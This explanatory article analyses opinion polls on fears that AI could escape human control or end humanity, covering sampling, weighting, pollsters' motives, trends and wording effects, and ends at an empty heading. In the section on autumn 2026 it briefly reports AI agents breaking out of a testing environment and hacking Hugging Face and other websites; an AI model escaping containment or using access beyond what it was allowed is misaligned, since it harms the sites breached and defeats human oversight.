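# Public opinion surveys on fear of losing human control over AI, and their use in advocacy

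## What these surveys measure and who runs them

Since the mid-2010s, pollsters, news organisations and campaign groups have asked the public whether artificial intelligence could escape human control or threaten humanity. The results vary widely. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported on September 30, 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Four months earlier, the magazine The Argument had found that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

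Both figures can be accurate. Someone who gives extinction a one-in-twenty chance may well be very concerned about it without calling it likely. The two pollsters also surveyed different groups at different times, one polling all adults and the other registered voters. Explaining the gap requires checking the question, sample, weighting and choice of headline behind each percentage, whether a campaigner or a campaigner's critic is quoting it.

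### Loss of control, and what people confuse with it

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. Specialists define the term differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, reserves it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include a temporary loss. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition in the literature and instead proposed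 a scale from deviations that people can contain fairly easily, through great damage that is hard to contain, to human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI caused enough disruption.

Most of the best-known survey questions are about extinction or a "threat to humanity", not about loss of control. In October 2025, YouGov and Yahoo asked 1,770 adults about both. Android Central reported in *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) that 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. So at least one respondent in ten thought loss of control was likely but the destruction of humanity was not. A person could also fear extinction without loss of control, for example if they worry that a government or a terrorist will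 end the world with AI that does exactly as it is told.

That last fear is about misuse, meaning harm done by people who use AI as a tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of control as a malfunction risk, separate from malicious use. Pollsters can also separate the two by asking about each. CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. Answers to a single question about whether AI threatens humanity don't show which of these risks people have in mind.

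Job loss is a more common worry than losing control of AI. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of adults surveyed in June 2026 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the same survey, 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. That question measures unease of every sort, and Pew found as early as 2021 that job loss was among the top reasons for it. Campaigners and journalists sometimes cite such figures as though they measured only fear of losing control of AI.

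Then there is the word "control" itself. About six in ten Americans want more of it, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), which sounds like a finding about loss of control until one reads the questionnaire. The answer that those people chose, in the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), was "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life". A person who cannot switch off the AI summaries in a search engine could choose it with a clear conscience. Other pollsters have used neighbouring ideas:

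- Dependence: 62% of adults in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, as The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction.
- Delegation: fewer than one adult in ten would let AI make the final call on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.
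- Ownership: the Foundation for American Innovation, in *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, cites 86% agreement that "full ownership and control" of the AI systems a business uses should be a priority for it.

Thinking that AI is advancing too fast is also different from fearing a loss of human control. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%. In October the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), which joins a news agency to a research institute at the University of Chicago, got 64% for "too fast". People can want a slower pace for the sake of their children, their town's electricity supply or their job. A truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* put jobs first, including his own. AP-NORC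 also asked directly about human control, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under it. This question is much closer to the subject, but it measures support for a policy, which even someone who thinks the danger is remote can share.

### From respondents to a percentage

A probability sample is chosen at random, and every member of the population has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that NORC builds its panel from randomly selected households, which it contacts by mail, email, telephone and in person. For its July 2026 survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) instead had interviewers call randomly generated telephone numbers.

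An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for rewards. Pollsters fill quotas from it, such as a set number of women or people over 65, so that the sample resembles the population. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through such panels for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

An open poll, such as a magazine's reader survey, is a questionnaire that anyone who sees the link may answer. This self-selection biases the result whenever the decision to answer is related to the opinion being measured.

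A pollster's description of a sample does not always show whether it is a probability sample. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraints on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 adults reached by text message and through a panel. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes them all as "randomly selected". Drawing names at random from a list gives a probability sample of the people on that list, but whether it also gives a probability sample of the country depends on how people got onto the list.

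After collecting the answers, the pollster weights them, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. For example, a survey might have 1,320 respondents, the number that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed in June and July 2026. In this invented example, adults under 30 are 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so the pollster counts each young respondent twice and each older one about 0.89 times. If 60% of the young and 40% of the rest say they fear losing control of AI, the raw result is 42% and the weighted one is 44%. The pollster publishes the 44% in the topline, which lists the survey's questions with the percentage giving each answer.

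Chance still plays a part, because another random draw would have brought in other people. The margin of error is the range of chance error to expect from random sampling. By convention pollsters set it so that 95 samples in 100 would land within it, and for a result near 50% the simple formula is

margin = 0.98 / √n

where n is the number of respondents. For 1,320 people that is 2.7 percentage points. Weighting widens it, since some people's answers now count for more than one person. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the sample's design and weighting inflate the variance. Doubling the young in the example would produce a design effect of only about 1.1, but Annenberg weighted on sex, race, education and region as well as age, and its real figure was 1.67. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives about 3.5 points, the margin that Annenberg reports.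 Its 1,320 respondents therefore carry about as much information as 790 from a simple random sample, and the invented 44% could stand for anything between roughly 40% and 48%.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't make this correction, since its margin of 2.2 points for 2,000 people is what the simple formula gives. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a margin of 4.2 points where the formula would give 3.1, which suggests that AIPI adjusted for weighting. But members of an opt-in panel have no known chance of selection, so the margin is valid only if weighting has made the sample behave like a random one.

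The margin of error also doesn't cover bias from wording or self-selection. Weighting can help with self-selection only for traits whose frequency in the whole population is known. AP-NORC (2026) adjusts for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote, with targets from a census survey and the election results. No census measures how many people worry about AI, so pollsters have no such target for that worry.

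### Who runs the polls, and why

University and non-profit pollsters mostly want to inform people and to be cited. Pew says its purpose is to inform the public, journalists and decision-makers. A series that runs for years is more useful to these organisations than one striking number, so they have a reason to keep the same question wording even when it no longer fits the debate very well.

News organisations often commission polls while a subject is in the news. Politico hired the London firm Public First to question 2,064 adults on September 13 to 15, 2026, just as warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were making headlines, and CBS News began its own interviews the next day. When other outlets report the results, their headline figures depend on which answers they count. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of Politico's respondents thought that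 AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze reported that more than half believe AI could wipe out humanity, which is true only if those who saw a moderate risk are included. It could have led with the 17% instead. News polls can still be careful. For *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Fox News used a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together, drew its sample at random from a voter file and warned readers that question wording and order can influence results.

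Advocacy groups want evidence to show legislators and reporters that the public is on their side. AIPI says it ran its June 2026 poll to document where likely voters stand on the main choices in AI regulation. Some groups also pay for message testing, which is polling meant to find which arguments change people's opinions. Industry groups want evidence for the opposing side, and look for voters who worry about lost jobs, higher costs or China getting ahead. A sponsor's interest in the result is a reason to read the topline results before the press release, but it doesn't make the figures wrong. AIPI published the full wording of its questions, so opponents can check them.

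Companies that survey their own users want to learn about their product and, often, to say something flattering about it. Their samples leave out anyone who avoids AI out of fear. Polling companies publish their own surveys partly as advertising. YouGov reported in *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* that 41% of Americans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, a figure that a hurried reader could easily mistake for one about AI.

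### From 2014 to 2026

Pollsters asked about AI long before they asked whether it could end the human race. In 1987 the firm Cambridge Reports found that 39% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 20% expected the opposite. The question about extinction came after the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. YouGov asked Americans that month whether they agreed with him, and reported in *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* that 27% thought it probably would and 50% thought it probably would not.

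In the spring of 2015, the Monmouth University Poll telephoned 1,005 adults and asked a question that became a reference point for how worried people were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Sixteen percent were very worried and 28% were somewhat worried, for a total of 44%. Among college graduates, the total was 28%. Hot Air reported in *Poll* (2019) that 57% of voters in a ScottRasmussen.com survey called AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race.

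The figures of 27%, 44% and 57% are not a reliable measure of change because each pollster asked a different question. Monmouth's series is a better guide because Monmouth repeated its 2015 question in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. The share who were worried had risen from 44% to 55% (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). The two surveys' published margins of error combine to about 6.5 points, or somewhat more after correcting the 2015 margin for the sample's design, so the 11-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), published by the research group AI Impacts the day after Monmouth released the result, reported that 55% "say AI could eventually pose an existential threat", although Monmouth had asked how worried people were.

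More polls followed within weeks, many prompted by a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults to replicate and extend a YouGov poll, asking about a pause, regulation and the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years. According to HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*, a Reuters poll of 4,415 adults found that 61% believed AI poses risks to humanity, 22% did not and 17% were unsure.

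Pew's broader question shows a different pattern over the same years. The share of respondents who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. It was 52% again in June 2026. The next group of polls on human survival and human control came that autumn, when Politico, CBS News, Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and ABC News all published results within about two months.

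## What surveys report about fear of losing control

The polls of autumn 2026 followed a summer of bad news about AI. In July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reported that agents from large technology firms had also breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and government agencies. Early in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Other current and former employees gave similar warnings, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in a blog post. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity*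 (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. President Donald Trump disagreed because he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China.

Politico, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC published their polls within about a month of Coxon's resignation, so their figures reflect opinion at a time of alarm. Surveys from 2025 and the first half of 2026 give some idea of what people thought before the resignation.

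### Whether AI could escape human control

YouGov and Yahoo asked the most direct of these questions in October 2025, and 63% of the adults surveyed thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose people, 33% chose agents, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

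Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the two dangers, so the 33% doesn't measure how many Americans fear autonomous AI. People who were very worried about both had to pick one, and so did people who were only mildly worried about either. The answers do show which danger concerns people more. Misuse led by 19 points despite recent warnings about rogue agents, which Quinnipiac mentioned when it introduced its results. CBS News found the same order that month when it asked about each danger separately.

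The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave voters another forced choice, between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards the economy. Loss of control has come second in both pairings, even though a majority called it likely when YouGov asked about it on its own. Real data therefore supports both a campaigner who says that most Americans expect AI to escape control and a critic who says that most Americans worry more about something else.

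### Whether AI threatens human survival

Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 73% in the headline is the sum of the first two answers.

Politico's pollster, Public First, asked about the size of the risk instead, and 17% of Americans called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. The remaining 37% saw a lower risk or none, or did not know. Politico combined the three strongest answers and wrote that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* repeated that sentence.

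The two polls differ mainly in their milder answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% were "somewhat concerned", for a total of 73%. In the Public First poll, 37% gave one of the two strongest answers and 26% saw a "moderate" risk, for a total of 63%. The polls asked different people different questions, so the similarity between 38% and 37% may be a coincidence. Still, it would be reasonable to conclude that somewhat more than a third of American adults took the danger very seriously that September, and that another quarter to a third shared the concern less strongly.

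Earlier surveys produced lower figures, mostly with more demanding questions. Rowland's *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* gives the full results of a Noble Predictive Insights survey of 2,527 registered voters, conducted from April 15 to 18, 2025. Voters chose one of several statements about AI. A third (33%) chose the statement that AI threatens humanity and that the federal government must regulate it. Another 31% said that AI would eliminate many jobs without threatening humanity, and also wanted regulation. A further 13% opposed regulating the industry but wanted help for people who lose their jobs, 7% opposed regulation and thought existing unemployment programmes were good enough, and 14% were not sure. Voters who saw a threat to humanity but distrusted regulators had no matching statement to choose, so the 33% combines a belief about danger with a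 view about policy.

In mid-2025 YouGov found that 43% of Americans worried that AI could contribute to human extinction, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The Argument's 27% comes from a survey that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely, conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. All of these figures predate the September warnings, but the questions differ too much from Quinnipiac's for a comparison to show a rise since then.

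YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that when people in several Western countries chose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. This suggests that few people see AI as the leading threat to the species, but it is little evidence of how many see it as a threat at all. The result can be consistent with the higher figures in other surveys, because someone who thinks AI poses a moderate risk of destroying humanity could still rank three other dangers above it. That person would count among the 63% in Politico's poll but not among YouGov's 9% to 16%.

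### What people want the government to do

AP-NORC asked about human control as one of several goals for the government, in its survey from September 24 to 28, 2026. About eight in ten adults rated it extremely or very important, and the Los Angeles Times reported that protecting the country's workforce did about as well. Most adults also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important, while about half said so of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. (Pointer presents those last two results as beliefs about the government's motives, which misreads the question.)

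Innovation scored about 30 points lower than human control, so respondents were not simply calling everything on the list important. But hardly anyone opposes keeping AI under human control in principle, and the item mentioned no trade-off. Quinnipiac included one when it asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed down development, and 86% were in favour and 9% against. On guardrails for AI in general, 74% of its respondents called them very important, 17% somewhat important, 3% not so important and 4% not important at all.

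Distrust of the companies may explain part of this. In Quinnipiac's survey, 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% not so much and 45% none. The public wants the government to keep AI under control, but it doesn't have much faith in politicians either. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party they trusted more on the subject, 23% said the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, while nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own side was better equipped to handle AI.

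Support for AI regulation is a poor measure of fear, because many people who are optimistic about AI also want it. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share who answered "too little" was 83% among people who expected AI's impact to be very negative, 57% among those who expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 43% among the small group who expected a very positive impact.

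Support for stopping or pausing AI development depends on what other options a survey offers. Quinnipiac gave four options for what AI companies should do, and 30% of respondents said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. Public First asked only whether to pause, because AI is good enough now and a pause would reduce the risks, or to continue for the sake of significant benefits. With no option to slow down, 48% of Americans chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know.

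The highest figure comes from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute (2025). Its survey, published in October 2025, found just under two thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both. A person can hold both views by wanting a pause first and slow development afterwards. But the overlap shows why fewer people choose a pause when slowing down is a separate option, as it was in Quinnipiac's poll. CBS News likewise summarised its September results as a wish to slow development, not stop it.

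On the simpler question of whether AI is moving too fast, 64% of people in AP-NORC's survey said it is, 27% said the pace is "about right" and 8% said "too slow", which leaves almost nobody undecided. The Pew Research Center found 63% for too fast, 19% for the right pace, 2% for too slowly and 16% not sure. Many unsure people may say "about right" when a pollster doesn't make it easy to answer "not sure", in which case AP-NORC's 27% would overstate how many people are content with the pace.

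### Differences between countries

Politico's poll covered Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom as well as the United States. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. In every country, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none.

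That total combines answers of different strength. Averaged over the six countries, 12% thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed and 25.8% saw a moderate risk, which leaves between 17% and 27% who saw a significant risk. Americans matched the average for moderate risk, at 26%. The only difference these figures show is in near certainty, which 17% of Americans chose, and this implies an average of about 11% in the other five countries.

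*Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk of humanity's destruction, practically the same as the 63% in the United States, and that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to. A newspaper could truthfully report that the French and the Americans fear AI equally, but unless it kept the response categories apart, readers would not learn how many in either country thought destruction almost certain. The choice of category also affects the reported percentage far more than the choice of country. The lowest and highest countries differ by 10 points, while the American figure is 46 points higher for "at least moderate" than for "almost certainly".

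Support for a pause varied even less, from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, according to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from the Romanian outlet Digi24. Between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports that 53% of Canadians and Britons would let their country fall behind in AI in exchange for safety. By contrast, nearly half of Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 said the United States should not yield to other countries, even if staying ahead means taking risks.

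People in English-speaking countries are usually more pessimistic about AI than people in continental Europe. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that in a nine-country survey from 2026, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. YouGov found the same divide in its survey of Western countries. However, France resembles the English-speaking countries in its level of concern that AI could destroy humanity. These findings are compatible, because a person can think that AI does little harm now and still fear what it may do later.

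In May 2026, before the summer's incidents, King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reported that 41% of the British public were afraid of AI. Only 24% thought it was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. Nearly half (48%) would rather avoid AI, but 43% expected to use it in the future and 26% did not. In September, YouGov asked Britons whether the end of all human life through AI was "realistic" or "unrealistic" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Someone who sees a moderate risk could give either answer. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from the same month, also reported growing worry, but about AI's impact in general, including on jobs.

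Surveys that reach beyond Europe and North America ask broader questions. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported on another Public First survey, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about their concern and excitement over AI in daily life. According to Tangermann's *Désabusé et Méfiant*, a significant share of them were more concerned than excited. Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) devotes a chapter to the results.

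Neither survey separates fear of losing control from worry about work or deepfakes, so a respondent in Lagos who ranks AI among the top concerns may be thinking of any of these. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws mainly on North American and European surveys and warns against generalising from them, because attitudes can differ a lot between cultures. Claims about what "the world" thinks of human extinction from AI therefore rest on surveys from a few rich Western countries.

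The table sets out the main results by subject. Where a pollster published several answers, the percentages stand separately.

| Pollster, date and sample | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human control** | | | |
| YouGov/Yahoo, October 2025, 1,770 US adults | Will AI become too advanced for humans to control? | 63% likely | Android Central |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30, 2026, US adults | Which is more concerning, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous agents harming it? | 52% people, 33% agents, 2% no harm, 12% no opinion | Quinnipiac University Poll |
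| **Human survival** | | | |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30, 2026, US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Public First/Politico, September 13–15, 2026, 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Blaze Media |
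| Public First/Politico, September 13–15, 2026, over 2,000 people in each of six countries | Same question | Average: 12% almost certain, 25.8% moderate. Range: 55–65% at least moderate, 22–33% very low or none | Irtafax |
| The Argument, May 29–June 3, 2026, 3,008 US registered voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely | The Argument |
| YouGov, mid-2025, Americans | Are you worried that AI could contribute to extinction? | 43% worried | Longterm Wiki |
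| Noble Predictive Insights, April 15–18, 2025, 2,527 US registered voters | Which statement about AI and regulation is closest to your view? | 33% threat to humanity, regulate; 31% threat to jobs only, regulate; 13% don't regulate, help workers; 7% don't regulate, existing help is enough; 14% not sure | Rowland |
| YouGov, several Western countries | Which three causes of human extinction are likeliest? | 9–16% robots or AI, 53–65% nuclear war | YouGov |
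| **Government and pace** | | | |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026, US adults | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important | Los Angeles Times |
| AP-NORC, same survey | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
| Pew, February 17–23, 2026, US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
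| Quinnipiac, published September 30, 2026, US adults | What should AI companies do? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 23% other options or no opinion | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Public First/Politico, September 13–15, 2026, 2,064 US adults | Pause development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | Blaze Media |
| Future of Life Institute, published October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Do you support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two thirds support it | Future of Life Institute |

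### Parties, age groups and users

American parties differ over AI, though less than over most political subjects. Politico sorted its respondents by their vote in the 2024 presidential election and found that 61% on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Nearly all of the difference was in the share who saw a significant risk, which was 17% on the right and 26% on the left. The share who saw a moderate risk was 27% on the right and 29% on the left, and 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

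The sides are further apart on what to do. On the left, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue, compared with 44% and 40% among Trump voters. If Trump voters made up about a third of the sample, chance alone could produce a lead of up to nearly seven points, so the four-point lead does not establish that they prefer a pause. Politico's data do show, however, that they are far from united behind Trump's opposition to one.

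AP-NORC found a larger gap two weeks later, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI is developing too fast. An Economist/YouGov poll from May 29 to June 1 had found much less disagreement, with 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents saying the same (YouGov, 2026). Republicans may have moved towards Trump's position once he was publicly arguing against a slowdown, or the results may differ because AP-NORC and YouGov recruit and question people differently. Only a pollster who asked the same question before and after September could tell which explanation is right.

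Republicans don't object to regulation as such. Annenberg found that 53% of them thought the government had done too little about AI.

Surveys partly conflict on age. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of people over 60. In the Economist/YouGov poll, however, adults under 45 were more relaxed, with 28% calling the pace about right compared with 18% of older people. The polls used different age bands, and people in their thirties and early forties may account for the discrepancy. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 somewhat supports this explanation. It found that 53% of those aged 18 to 29 expected AI to have a negative impact, compared with 47% of those aged 30 to 49, 36% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or over. The youngest group had only 222 members, but the 21-point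 gap between the youngest and oldest groups exceeds the about 11 points that chance would explain, even after correcting for weighting.

Some critics argue that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said of the Politico results that fear is running ahead of experience. In support of his view, Magyar Nemzet notes that a third of respondents had used AI software extremely rarely or never. If he is right, the fear should fade as people get used to the technology.

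Annenberg's data only partly fit his explanation. Among heavy users of AI, 34% expected a negative impact, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of people who don't use it. Non-users were more likely to expect a very negative impact (35%) and to be unsure (23%), so some experience of AI does seem to go with more settled opinions. But only heavy users had more favourable opinions, and even among them, more expected harm than benefits (23%). The Foundation for American Innovation also found that optimism rose with use. Neither result shows whether the use or the optimism came first, since people who like AI presumably use it more.

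Using AI may not help people understand it either. In July 2026, researchers at Rutgers University surveyed a nonrandom online sample of 5,154 adults. One of them, Katherine Ognyanova, concluded that people's confidence in their knowledge of AI seems to grow considerably faster with use than the knowledge itself.

Attitudes differ more consistently by sex. Men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries in the survey that Social Europe discusses.

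### Change over time

Only a question repeated in the same words can show whether opinion has changed, and few questions about survival or control have been repeated that way. Monmouth did repeat its question, finding 44% worried in 2015 and 55% in 2023, but both polls came before most of the events that now dominate the debate. Quinnipiac asked 1,819 adults in May 2023 whether AI would threaten humanity or help it, and 54% said threaten while 31% said help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). The 19-point gap between that 54% and the 73% of September 2026 may not reflect a rise in fear, because the older question forced a choice between harm and help, while the newer one let people be somewhat concerned and hopeful at once.

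Comparing answers to different questions can just as easily produce a false decline. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, 38% very concerned and 42% somewhat. The headline figure in September was 73%, but that question was about human survival. Someone in the industry could still present the two figures as a seven-point fall in concern.

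Quinnipiac asked one relevant question in both March and September, about whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% said more harm, 34% said more good and 13% had no opinion, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. The escapes from test environments and the warnings from Anthropic's staff all happened between the two polls.

There are a few ways to explain the lack of movement. The simplest is that the question asks about daily life. An agent that hacks into a website for software developers does nothing to most people's day, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. It is also possible that people who already disliked AI took the news as confirmation while everyone else ignored it. And polls are blunt instruments for measuring change. When each of two surveys has a margin of error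 of 3.5 points, the margin on the difference between them is

√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5 points

so a real shift of three or four points would be hard to tell from chance.

Opinion on the pace of AI development shows no sign of a jump in September either. The share saying "too fast" was 63% in Pew's February survey, 71% in a YouGov poll from May 9 to 11, and 64% in AP-NORC's survey at the end of September. Because of differences between the pollsters, these figures can't establish a decline, but if the September news had caused a large change, the last figure would probably be the highest.

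Longer-term trends differ by survey question. Gallup (2026) and Bentley University have run the same survey since 2023, and found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026. The change was sharpest among young adults. The share of people under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% the next year, then rose to 36% and to 47% in 2026. Pew's measure of general unease has hardly moved since 2023, and the Foundation for American Innovation reports that the share of voters who say AI makes them worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. People may worry less about AI as they get used to it, even as their opinion of it worsens.

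The share of adults who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI did not rise between April 2025 (47%) and March 2026 (45%), according to trend data from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Quinnipiac's September question about human survival is better suited than most to tracking opinion, because it has four graded answers and doesn't refer to a particular event. It will measure change only if Quinnipiac asks it again in the same words.

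## How the wording of a question changes the result

The cleanest way to measure the effect of wording is a split-sample experiment. The pollster divides respondents at random, gives each group a different version of the question and compares the answers. The groups differ only by chance, so a gap too large to be explained by chance must come from the wording. Few pollsters run such experiments on fear of AI. Much of the evidence comes instead from surveys that ask the same people about one subject in several ways. Comparisons between separate polls are weaker evidence.

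### Agreeing with a statement

Many pollsters present a statement about AI and ask whether people agree with it. Some respondents tend to agree whatever the statement is, which researchers call acquiescence. They may be tired or polite, or they may have no opinion and agree by default. Krosnick (1999) estimated the effect at around 10% in *Survey Research*, a review of the field, and Braun (2025) cites this figure in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*.

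A pollster can measure acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement regardless of its content, by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 60% of one half agree that people will lose control of AI, while 50% of the other half agree that people will keep control and everyone else disagrees. The share who appear to expect a loss of control is then 60% in the first half but 50% in the second. If acquiescence is equally strong in both halves, the best estimate is 55%, and acquiescence has added 5 points to agreement with each statement.

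Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the effect of wording in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, for which they surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. Of these, 47.9% agreed that AI "is likely to cause human extinction", and 57.2% agreed that humanity "will be able to control powerful AI systems". The two shares add up to 105%, which suggests that some people agreed with both statements. Someone who fears that people will misuse AI could consistently agree with both, but most of these respondents probably didn't have misuse in mind.

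Opinion on the pace of AI shows a similar gap. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to choose between answers, 48.9% said AI development was too fast, 30.0% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 18.6% were not sure. In the same sample, 71.0% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." Roughly one respondent in five seems to have supported regulation to slow AI development without calling its pace too fast.

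Respondents do not agree with every statement, though. Only 29.8% of the sample agreed that the welfare of robots and AIs is one of the world's most important social issues, and 26.8% supported giving them legal rights. People with firm views can resist a statement they dislike. The risk of inflated agreement is greater on subjects that respondents have hardly thought about, and the control of future AI systems must be one of those subjects for many of them. Pollsters neglect acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, a study of agree/disagree scales, found that political scientists frequently overlook it too.

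### Two questions in one

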